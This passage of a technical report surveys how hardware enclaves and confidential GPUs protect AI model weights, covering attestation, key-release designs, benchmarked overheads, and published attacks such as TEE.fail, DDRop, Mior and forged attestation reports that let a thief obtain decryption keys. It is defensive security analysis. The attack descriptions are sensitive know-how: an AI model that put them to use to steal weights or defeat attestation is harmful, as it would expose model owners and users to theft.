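A server's main memory sits in modules outside the processor, where someone with physical access could try to read it, so TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt it. An AES circuit in the processor encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back, so the weights are readable only inside the processor chip. Each virtual machine has a different temporary key.

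The H100 holds weights in plaintext in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for as long as the model is loaded, unlike the general description of enclaves in RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, in which data in memory stays encrypted until a computation needs it. The HBM sits in the same sealed package as the GPU chip, and NVIDIA relies on that package being difficult to open. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) note that opening it would probably destroy the chip, and that NVIDIA's security claims don't cover this kind of attack.

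Sources differ on whether Blackwell, the generation after the H100, encrypts its HBM. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100 does, though they could not rent one to test. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but it measures speed and does not check security. NVIDIA's own white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), lists encrypted links between GPUs as an improvement in Blackwell but does not mention encrypted HBM.

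NVIDIA describes memory encryption for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU package and easier to probe. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode did not slow the B200's memory, although encryption slowed the links between GPUs. The safest assumption is that the B200, like the H100, holds readable weights in its HBM.

### How the hardware identifies the code

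Isolation doesn't protect the weights if the program inside the enclave is malicious, so the owner needs to know which program is running. In a process called measured boot, each stage of the startup software computes a hash of the next stage before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the software changes. The hardware records the hashes and signs them with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, which produces the attestation document.

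Gu and colleagues traced how this works on an H100. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacturing. At startup, the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. A checking program in the virtual machine then goes through these steps:

1. It follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
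2. It checks the signature on the GPU's report, which has room for 64 measurements of firmware and settings.
3. It compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of its software.

If everything matches, the virtual machine can start using the GPU. The process shows that the GPU is genuine and runs firmware that NVIDIA approved, but not that the firmware is free of flaws.

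### How the key reaches the enclave

The 2025 design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic uses attestation to control who can decrypt the weights. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays in a key service, encrypts the data key.

1. The owner encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage, along with the encrypted data key.
2. The host starts the enclave. The program inside is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, and it can communicate only through a channel to the host's software. The encrypted weights arrive through that channel.
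3. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation document that includes the public key.
4. The enclave sends this document and the encrypted data key to the key service.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the approved program. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key, and sends it back.
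6. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and begins to answer prompts.

The host relays all these messages but can't read the data key, because the private key never leaves the enclave. It also can't substitute its own public key, because the hardware would not sign that key together with the approved program's measurements.

The same mechanism can also protect users' prompts. If a user's software checks the attestation document and encrypts the prompt with the enclave's public key, the host can't read the prompt. Otherwise the host decrypts the prompt and passes it on, and only the weights stay hidden.

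*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that suits this process. The format encrypts each weight matrix with its own key and includes the conditions under which a key service may release those keys. Software can decrypt matrices one at a time as it needs them. However, the names and dimensions of the matrices stay readable, which reveals much of the model's architecture. The format also protects only the file, so without an enclave, anyone who receives the keys can decrypt the weights and copy them.

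### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service.

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service | It can already check attestation documents | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the owner's account, can change the release rules |
| A machine the owner controls | Nobody can change the rules through the cloud account | The owner has to build and secure the service, and connect to it over an outside network |
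| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | It is difficult to build, especially if the enclave has no permanent storage |

The first is the most convenient, but an attacker could get the key without breaking the enclave, as in the earlier example of a stolen administrator account. The second avoids that problem but requires the owner to write its own code to check attestation documents, and a mistake in that code could release the key to a fake enclave.

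RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the third option. One way to build it is to keep an enclave running permanently and store the key in its encrypted memory. But if the enclave stopped, the key would be lost. An owner who had destroyed all unencrypted copies of the weights, as the paper also suggests, could then lose the model.

An enclave needs the key only when it loads the model, so the owner can leave the key service offline the rest of the time if the model is particularly dangerous. The owner also has to withdraw approval from old versions of the enclave program. Otherwise an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, which would still pass attestation and receive the key.

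### Why everyone has to check the code

The hardware does not stop the enclave's own program from sending out the weights once they are decrypted, so their security depends on what that program does. A program that hid a few weights in each answer would still pass attestation if the key service had approved its hash.

The model's owner needs to know that the program doesn't leak weights, and the user and the host need to know that it doesn't leak prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all three be able to read the source code. Reading it isn't enough, though, because the enclave runs a compiled program, and whoever compiles it could add code that isn't in the source. An intruder on the build machine could secretly do the same.

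A reproducible build solves this by ensuring that every step, from compiling the code to packaging the enclave image, always produces the same bytes from the same source. Each party can then build the program independently and check that its hash matches the one in the attestation document. A developer that hosts its own models could use the same method internally, requiring separate teams to each approve a version so that no single employee could slip in code that copies the weights.

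If the build isn't reproducible, experts can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, but this takes more work. Keeping the program small also helps. An AI service normally includes large libraries such as PyTorch, and with TDX or SEV-SNP an entire operating system, any of which could contain a flaw. Outsiders can't inspect some of the trusted code. Gu and colleagues point out that most of NVIDIA's confidential computing system is proprietary, so outsiders can check that the GPU runs NVIDIA's firmware but not what all of that firmware does.

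### Extending the enclave to a GPU

Large models need GPUs, which are separate devices from the processor. NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a virtual machine protected by TDX or SEV-SNP. The NVIDIA driver in that virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and use it to derive keys for everything they exchange.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory, so data travels through an unprotected area called a bounce buffer. The driver encrypts the data and places it in the buffer, and the GPU fetches it and decrypts it into its own protected memory. The encryption method, AES-GCM, also detects changes to the data, and a counter stops an attacker from resending an old message. The processor's enclave therefore decrypts the weights with the owner's data key, and the GPU decrypts them again after the driver has re-encrypted them for the transfer.

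The GPU also blocks direct access by the host. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all of the roughly four million addresses through which a host normally controls an H100. In ordinary mode, about 8% returned non-zero values. In confidential mode, only 1,042 (0.02%) did. The researchers want NVIDIA to explain what those addresses are for.

An owner can also attach a GPU without a confidential mode to an enclave, if the hardware or hypervisor prevents other software from using the GPU. But the weights then travel to the GPU unencrypted, so someone with a probe on the connection could record them.

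### Links between GPUs

Models too large for one GPU run on several, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink connections. On H100 servers, one protected virtual machine can use eight GPUs, but the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic, but adds that equipment for reading NVLink may be hard to obtain. Inference doesn't normally send weights over these links, but the intermediate results could reveal prompts, and an attacker with enough of a layer's inputs and outputs might be able to solve for its weights.

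Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, which is enough for a trillion weights at one byte each, but not at two. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the company's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protected area to 72 GPUs.

Beyond that area, communication becomes much slower. GPUs can usually send data directly to a network card, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the processor and its bounce buffers. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 normally. The slower connection also makes it harder to run prefill and decoding on separate machines, because the key-value cache has to move between them.

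### Measured costs on the H100

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud, with and without confidential mode. Confidential mode reduced the number of tokens produced per second by between 4.4% and 7.5%. The loss was smaller with larger batches and longer prompts, because the GPU then spent more time calculating and less time communicating with the CPU.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, July 2026) found larger losses. The study tested Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on Google's cloud, both with requests arriving at a fixed rate and with a fixed number of requests in progress.

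| Model | Load | Normal | Confidential | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10 new requests per second | 1,459 tokens/s | 1,239 tokens/s | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 100 requests in progress | 1.54 requests/s | 1.32 requests/s | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 new requests per second | 994 tokens/s | 820 tokens/s | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50 requests in progress | 1.01 requests/s | 0.84 requests/s | 17% |

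The paper reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for the two fixed-rate tests because it divides the difference by the slower, confidential speed. The gaps in the table are percentages of the normal speed, so they show how much output the owner loses.

In the fixed-rate tests, confidential mode raised the average wait for the first token by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These figures are a poor guide to what a user of a well-run service would notice, because the tests overloaded the GPU. Requests for Mistral-7B arrived at 10 per second, but the GPU could complete only about 1.5, so users would have waited nearly five minutes even without confidential mode. Most of that wait was time spent in the queue, which grows with any loss of speed. With a fixed number of requests in progress, the typical time to complete one rose by 12–16% for Mistral-7B and, apart from one outlier, by about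 9% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The larger model's throughput also stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 normally. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point.

They did not measure where the time went, so their results alone can't explain why the losses were two to four times as large as those Chrapek and colleagues reported. The two studies used different processors, models and loads. Tests on newer GPUs suggest that software settings could also account for much of the difference.

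### Blackwell, and what causes the overhead

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested B200 GPUs in June 2026, running each model with and without confidential mode on the same machine. SGLang, in the table, is a widely used program for serving language models, and the patches adapt it to confidential mode.

| Model | GPUs | Software | Requests at once | Normal, tokens/s | Confidential, tokens/s | Loss |
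|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Standard SGLang | 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | Standard SGLang | 64 | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 4 | Patched SGLang | 32 | 2,458 | 2,420 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | Patched SGLang | 32 | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% |

A second session with MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs showed a 2.8% loss in speed. NVIDIA reports that confidential inference runs at up to 98% of normal speed, a best-case figure that agrees with the better results here.

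Confidential mode's overhead comes from communication between the processor and the GPU. The GPU's arithmetic runs at normal speed, because the GPU calculates on unencrypted numbers in its own memory. During decoding, the processor sends the GPU short commands for every token. Each command took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. With vLLM, another serving program, a small model needed about 185 commands per decoding step. The extra 12 microseconds per command added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and throughput fell by a third.

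Engineers can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the commands in advance as a CUDA graph, which the processor launches with a single command. In a test program with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the commands separately, but only 1.04 times as long with one graph. Larger batches also help, because each step produces more tokens for the same number of commands.

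The 39% loss for Qwen3-8B had a different cause. After each step, the GPU sends the chosen tokens back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts the next step while the CPU copies them, but in confidential mode the standard software waits for the copy to finish. As a result, the GPU was busy only 57% of the time, down from 74%. Nemotron lost little because its design prevents this overlap even outside confidential mode.

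The main patch moves the copying to a separate thread so that the GPU doesn't have to wait. With the patches, Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU lost at most 0.6% with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. In ten other tests with different prompt and answer lengths, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. But the patches were not yet standard in the main serving programs, and an owner who switched on confidential mode without them could see a much larger loss.

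With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software can't remove. It slowed typical exchanges between GPUs by about 10%, and short messages took four times as long. Much of this traffic occurs during prefill, so the performance loss shrinks as answers get longer. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, it fell from 14.4% with 256-token answers to about 1% with 2,048-token answers.

Using fewer GPUs reduces the traffic. In confidential mode, four GPUs produced about 97% as many tokens per second as eight, and lost less to encryption. The loss also depends on how the software divides the model. When it split the attention matrices between GPUs, the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For Qwen3.5-397B, with whole attention matrices on each GPU, the loss shrank from 11% to 2% over the same range. The two tests used different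 models, so only the direction of each trend is informative.

Owners who want to protect weights before a model is finished can train it in confidential mode. On eight B200s, this made each training step 11–13% longer at 16-bit precision, again because of encrypted traffic between GPUs. At 8-bit precision, one model's steps took 24% longer, because the lower precision sped up the calculations but not the encrypted traffic.

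Confidential mode didn't increase power consumption, and it used only 0.7 GB of the B200's 183 GB of memory. But it makes performance problems harder to diagnose because the GPU disables its detailed timing and profiling tools, which an attacker could use to infer what it is calculating.

### Enclaves without a GPU

An owner can also run a small model entirely on an ordinary processor, where all main memory is encrypted. Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B this way on Intel server chips. SGX reduced performance by about 5–6%, and TDX by 5.5–10.7%. Part of TDX's overhead comes from running in a virtual machine, which slows a program by 2–5% even without the security features.

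These processors were also cheaper for small batches. A confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token, because it rents for far more and a small batch leaves much of it idle. The costs were about equal at a batch size of 128, and longer prompts also made the GPU relatively cheaper.

Larger models remove this advantage. Llama-2-70B didn't fit in one processor's memory, so the researchers spread it over two. Each token then took more than 200 milliseconds, which is slower than people typically read. In tests on two processors, encryption between the processors and poor placement of data in memory raised TDX's overhead to 12–24% and SGX's to as much as 230%.

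### Loading and swapping models

Confidential mode slows moving a model onto a GPU more than any other step, because all the weights have to pass through the encrypted bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid give speeds of 3.5 and about 10 gigabytes per second for this path, compared with 51.6 normally. The table shows what these speeds imply.

| Data sent to each GPU | Normal | Confidential, 10 GB/s | Confidential, 3.5 GB/s |
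|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB (8 billion weights at two bytes) | 0.3 s | 1.6 s | 4.6 s |
| 125 GB (a trillion weights at one byte, split among eight GPUs) | 2.4 s | 12.5 s | 36 s |
| 140 GB (70 billion weights at two bytes) | 2.7 s | 14 s | 40 s |

Half a minute hardly matters for a model that stays loaded for days. The enclave also has to fetch the weights from storage and decrypt them with the owner's key. Asad and Grunseid measured 13.9 gigabytes per second for one processor core. At that rate, decrypting a terabyte would take 72 seconds, but several cores could share the work.

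The delay matters more for a host that swaps many models on the same GPU. If it loaded a different 140-gigabyte model every five minutes, confidential mode would add 11 to 37 seconds to each load, or 4–12% of the GPU's time, on top of the losses during inference. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Martínez Ibarra and others that found slower swapping and lower throughput in confidential mode. The same bottleneck affects systems that keep part of a model or its key-value cache in CPU memory and fetch it when needed.

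Adding processor cores doesn't help, because the current software uses about one core to encrypt the data for each GPU. With 16 threads, transfers to the GPU were about half as fast as with one. NVIDIA recommends a recent version of the OpenSSL encryption library, which makes better use of each core. A more complete solution is to encrypt data directly on the connection between processor and GPU, which removes the bounce buffer. Blackwell GPUs support this, but encrypting the connection this way also requires a compatible processor, firmware and driver. It wasn't yet available on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested.

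## How enclaves have been broken

Researchers have read protected memory or forged attestations on Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the three main processor enclaves. Some attacks need only software on the host, and Intel and AMD usually fix those. Others need brief physical access to the server, and both companies exclude these attacks from the protection they promise. An attacker can also compromise a supplier, build system or signing key that the enclave depends on.

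### Attacks by the host's own software

An enclave shares its processor with the software it has to keep out. The hypervisor starts the protected virtual machine, decides when it runs, and uses the same caches. The hypervisor can exploit a flaw in the firmware, cause a fault, or use a side channel, an indirect clue such as the time an instruction takes.

Mior, an attack that a team at ETH Zurich published in November 2026, exploits a firmware flaw. SEV-SNP depends on a table that records who owns each page of memory, and a security processor on the chip fills in this table when the server starts. The team diverted some of the processor's writes to a graphics card, so the start-up seemed to succeed while part of the table stayed blank. The hypervisor could then switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and read or change its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to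 The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The team also copied a harmless program's measurement into a malicious virtual machine, which then passed attestation.

The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) and have a device such as a GPU. These requirements are modest for a hostile host. AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand an untrusted BIOS, and an AI server already contains GPUs. The team tested one Zen 5 processor and considers the two previous generations potentially vulnerable.

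Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week, is a side channel. When the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, part of the machine's saved state stays in the processor's cache. The cache uses a short hash of an address to predict where its data is, and different addresses can have the same hash. An attacker can therefore extract the protected data by picking an address with the same hash as the data's own address. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, but they had modified the machine to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could step through the program until the key appeared.

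AMD lists fixes for both attacks, dated August 12. Server makers have to distribute some of them through BIOS updates, and AMD planned to send server makers the Mior update only in December, after the attack was public. In the meantime, a model owner can check the firmware version in the attestation report and withhold the key to the weights from hosts that haven't updated.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reviews earlier software attacks on AMD's enclaves. One of these, CacheWarp, used a faulty processor instruction to return a virtual machine to an earlier state, which let the attacker corrupt what the machine did next. AMD fixed the flaw with an update.

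Other attacks work by reading the encrypted memory without decrypting it. AMD's encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext every time, so a hypervisor that can read the ciphertext can tell when a value recurs. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025), which is unrelated to Intel's Heracles chip, used such patterns to recover encryption keys, passwords and parts of the operating system's memory. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights in a similar way. AMD's newer processors have an option called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory, but it did not stop Mior.

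### Old firmware and the signing key

Checking firmware versions works only if a host can't lie about its version. AMD enforces this with a chain of hashes. If version 3 of the firmware receives a secret value, hashing that value gives the secret for version 2, and hashing again gives the secret for version 1. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an attacker who breaks version 1 can't sign a report as version 3. But the chain starts from one root secret in the chip, and anyone who has it can sign as any version.

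Shen and Qin used software alone to extract this root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They installed old firmware, used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, then exploited missing write protection on the fuses that store the secret. With the secret, an attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version.

AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This is a weak answer, because AMD introduced the hash chain so that a break of old firmware wouldn't endanger machines that report running new firmware, and on Milan the chain fails to do that. The flaw is also in start-up code that AMD can't change after manufacture. An owner of valuable weights would do best not to release keys to Milan processors.

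### Why server memory is exposed

Physical attacks on memory use an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. All data passing through it is encrypted, but the encryption on current servers has two weaknesses.

One weakness is that the memory encryption is deterministic. If a memory location holds 7 and its ciphertext is 512, the ciphertext will be 512 whenever that location holds 7 again. An attacker who knows what the location held at one moment can recognise the same value later, and can gradually build a record of which ciphertext matches which value. This works best for data with few possible values. It works poorly for reading weights directly, because the cipher encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and the eight two-byte weights in each block have too many possible combinations to list. A program that signs something with a secret key is an easier target, because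 it often looks up entries in a small table according to the digits of the key, so an attacker who recognises the entries learns the digits.

The other weakness is the lack of a freshness check. Suppose the processor writes 9 over the 7, but the interposer blocks the write. The processor later reads the old ciphertext, which decrypts correctly to 7, and cannot tell that the value is out of date.

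The original version of SGX used a tree of checksums to detect tampering with its memory. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), server processors replaced the tree with deterministic encryption, which has very low overhead but sacrifices resistance to physical attacks. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change also let Intel raise encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Enclaves therefore became practical for large models partly because manufacturers removed a defence.

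### The memory-bus attacks of 2025 and 2026

Four attacks exploited these weaknesses within about a year. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the first two devices, Battering RAM and WireTap, at $50 to $1,000.

| Attack | Memory type | What the device does | Enclaves affected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
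| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | SGX | Up to $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Blocks writes | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | $159 in parts |

Battering RAM followed BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same group in which a memory module reported twice its real size, so that two addresses pointed to the same memory location. Intel and AMD then added software checks at start-up. Battering RAM behaves normally during those checks and starts redirecting addresses afterwards. For this reason, KU Leuven, where part of the team works, calls this a hardware architecture problem.

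Battering RAM and WireTap work only on DDR4, an older type of memory, and Intel says they affect only its third-generation Xeon processors. TEE.fail extended the recording method to DDR5, which current servers use. Earlier work estimated that the recording equipment cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker must also control the host's operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes.

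On Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues recovered the key that certifies a machine's attestations from a single signing operation on a fully updated server. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted a signing key from ordinary encryption software running inside a protected virtual machine. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent this, because it stops the hypervisor from reading the memory but not a device attached to the memory bus.

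*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) is more capable because it changes what the processor reads. The researchers built a device that runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. After one visit to install it, the rest of the attack is done in software. On TDX, the firmware clears a new memory table by writing empty entries to it. When the device blocks those writes, the table keeps contents that the attacker chose, and the attacker can use it to reach any part of memory.

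The researchers used this access to put another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory in readable form. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They restored the original data afterwards, so the victim's attestation still looked normal. TDX's optional cryptographic integrity setting prevents this, but it does not stop the attacker from starting a malicious virtual machine and giving it the measurement of a trusted program. The setting is therefore not enough for a model owner, because a key service would accept the forged measurement and release the weights' key.

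Neither AMD nor Intel treats these attacks as flaws to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel (2025) took the same position and listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, so only new hardware can remove the weakness.

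### How a false enclave gets the weights

In the process described earlier, a key service releases the key that decrypts the weights after checking a signature and the hash of the enclave program. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can pass both checks without running an enclave. The attacker writes a report that contains the approved hash and the attacker's own public key, then signs it with the stolen key. The signature is valid, so the service encrypts the weights' key with the attacker's public key.

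The stolen key can come from a machine other than the one that runs the model. A thief could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and use the key to forge a report for the model owner's key service. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the service, but would never have to enter the data centre, so guards there couldn't prevent the attack. The service has to check which machine a report comes from, as well as what software the report lists.

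Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden points to the same gap in a widely used protocol for connecting to enclaves. An attacker can divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one, because the protocol checks the server's software but not its location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

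### Confidential GPUs

TEE.fail also defeated the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs without compromising a GPU. Chuang and colleagues first forged the processor's attestation, then passed off a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own. Users of a language-model service would have seen both checks pass while the model ran with no protection. A repost of a news story, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, explains that NVIDIA's attestation reports aren't tied to a particular virtual machine, and lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as confidential GPUs.

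An interposer can't reach the memory inside an H100's package, so this result doesn't show that anyone can read weights out of the GPU itself. But the enclave on the Intel or AMD processor beside the GPU decrypts the weights before passing them on, so an attacker who breaks that enclave can get them.

Two other GPU attacks from 2026 are less direct threats to weights. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU and can be divided among several customers. By timing how data moved between the processor's memory and the GPU's, one customer could identify with about 90% accuracy which language model another was running, and estimate the length of its prompt to within about five tokens. The attack did not reveal weights, and it targeted the partitions between customers, not confidential mode. NVIDIA responded that the leak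 was coarse and not a security issue.

GPUBreach exploits a weakness in GPU memory to take complete control of a computer, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. Control of the host alone shouldn't expose weights in a working enclave, since enclaves are designed to resist a hostile host. But it does give an outside attacker the starting point for attacks like Mior and Skyfall.

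Few attacks on confidential GPUs have been published, but this is weak evidence that the GPUs are secure. Gu and colleagues found NVIDIA's system hard to inspect, so researchers have had less chance to find flaws in it than in Intel's and AMD's processors.

### Suppliers, build systems and signing keys

An attacker who corrupts the enclave before it starts may not need any of these methods. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list manufacturers as a risk, since someone could plant a flaw in a company's source code or tamper with equipment on its way to the data centre. DDRop makes such tampering easier, because a memory module could arrive with the device already attached.

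In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that run inside the processor. Shen and Qin describe how an attacker could load microcode that AMD had never approved and undermine everything that depends on it, including SEV-SNP. AMD issued updates that fix the flaw and raise the version number in attestation reports, so owners can refuse processors without the fix.

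Build systems have had simpler failures. A 2016 security review cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic found that tools for building SGX enclaves were downloaded from the manufacturer's website over an unencrypted connection. Anyone who controlled the network could have substituted tools that added malicious code to every enclave built with them. Reproducible builds help detect this tampering, but only if the parties comparing results don't all use the same corrupted tools.

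The worst case would be theft of a manufacturer's root key. A thief who extracts one machine's key can impersonate that machine, but a model owner can block that key. With the root key, a thief could fake as many machines as needed, and model owners would have to stop trusting every processor that depends on it.

### Why a thief would take the key

The size of a large model offers some protection against slow leaks. In the PAGE404 experiments, two cooperating programs secretly passed each other about 8,500 bits per second across a boundary that should have separated them. At that speed, copying a terabyte of weights would take 30 years, but copying a 256-bit decryption key would take 0.03 seconds.

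Most of the attacks above are suited to stealing keys. Skyfall recovers the small amount of data in a processor's registers, and TEE.fail recovers a signing key a few digits at a time. A thief who has the decryption key can fetch the encrypted weights from ordinary storage and decrypt them elsewhere. A limit on traffic leaving the inference servers wouldn't stop this unless it also covered the storage.

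Changing a stolen key doesn't help if the thief already has a copy of the file it decrypts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise owners not to protect too many copies of a model with one key, and to log every use of the key service. With separate keys, a leaked key opens fewer stolen files, but a thief needs only one file and its key to run the model. Logs can reveal a request from a false enclave, though perhaps only after the service has answered it. Owners should therefore watch access to the encrypted files as closely as access to the key.

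### What the vendors' exclusion means in practice

Intel and AMD say they don't promise protection against physical attacks in their current products. That position is reasonable for much of cloud computing, because data centres have guards, cameras and locked cages, and a remote intruder can't install a circuit board. But model owners often buy enclaves to protect weights from the company that has the machine, and that company can open the case. For its two highest security levels, RAND recommends enclaves that include protection against physical attacks.

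Two checks reduce the risk. Location checks confirm that a machine is in a known data centre, and an approved list restricts which processors can receive keys. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing both. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a related defence, in which an organisation endorses the machines it is responsible for. These measures stop a thief who extracts an attestation key from a server at home, but not someone who attaches a device to an approved machine.

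In a rented cloud, the enclave still makes theft much harder. An attacker needs both control of the host's software and a few minutes of physical access to the right server, and a large cloud company can ensure that few employees have both. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might still be able to carry out the attack, including technicians, contractors, and authorities who compel the company to give them access. Location checks also depend on what the cloud company reports about its own buildings. The enclave therefore protects the model's owner against outside intruders and most individual employees, but not against a cloud company that decides to steal the model.

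Enclaves offer the weakest protection on a customer's premises, where the customer controls the software and the hardware. A location check would only confirm that the customer has the machine. Sealed cabinets and contracts may deter an ordinary business, but today's enclaves are not a reliable way to keep highly valuable weights from a customer with $159 in parts and the skill to use them.

A developer that hosts its own models can protect them best, because it can list every processor it owns, release keys only to those, and keep software administrators from entering the server rooms alone. A network intruder then has to find an unpatched software flaw, so fast firmware updates matter more than protection against interposers. The main remaining physical risks are two employees working together and equipment altered before delivery.

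## Why security engineers choose enclaves for weights

Despite these attacks, the best-known guides to protecting weights recommend enclaves, partly for their speed, but also because of how a system returns answers and who has to hold the keys.

### RAND's five levels

RAND ranks security by the attackers that a system could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

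| Level | Attackers | Examples of added protection for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypted storage and a log of who opens the weights |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Copies only on servers, with keys in a key management system |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, which staff can use only through restricted software |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Enclaves, and hardware limits on outgoing data |
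| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A fully isolated network, or purpose-built devices that never release the weights |

At level 4, RAND sets three conditions for an enclave:

- It has to resist physical attacks.
- It has to generate the key that encrypts the weights, and that key can never leave it.
- It can run only signed code that auditors have checked, and that code can output nothing except the model's response.

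Current products don't meet the first condition, because Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Owners can meet the second, but only with difficult engineering. They can meet the third for their own program but not for NVIDIA's firmware, most of which outsiders can't inspect. Turning on confidential mode today is therefore not enough to reach level 4.

For level 5, RAND proposes a device modelled on the hardware security module, a sealed box that uses secret keys without releasing them. The new device would hold the weights and offer inference and a restricted form of fine-tuning, with circuits that make any other output impossible. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and considered level 5 unachievable at the time.

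RAND's recommendations don't mention homomorphic encryption at any security level. RAND doesn't explain why, but it says it left out level 5 measures that needed novel research or might not be feasible, so the omission is weak evidence against FHE. RAND explicitly supports enclaves and describes this as one of two points of overwhelming agreement among its experts, even though they considered GPU enclaves not yet ready for production.

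### Later standards and the laboratories' own statements

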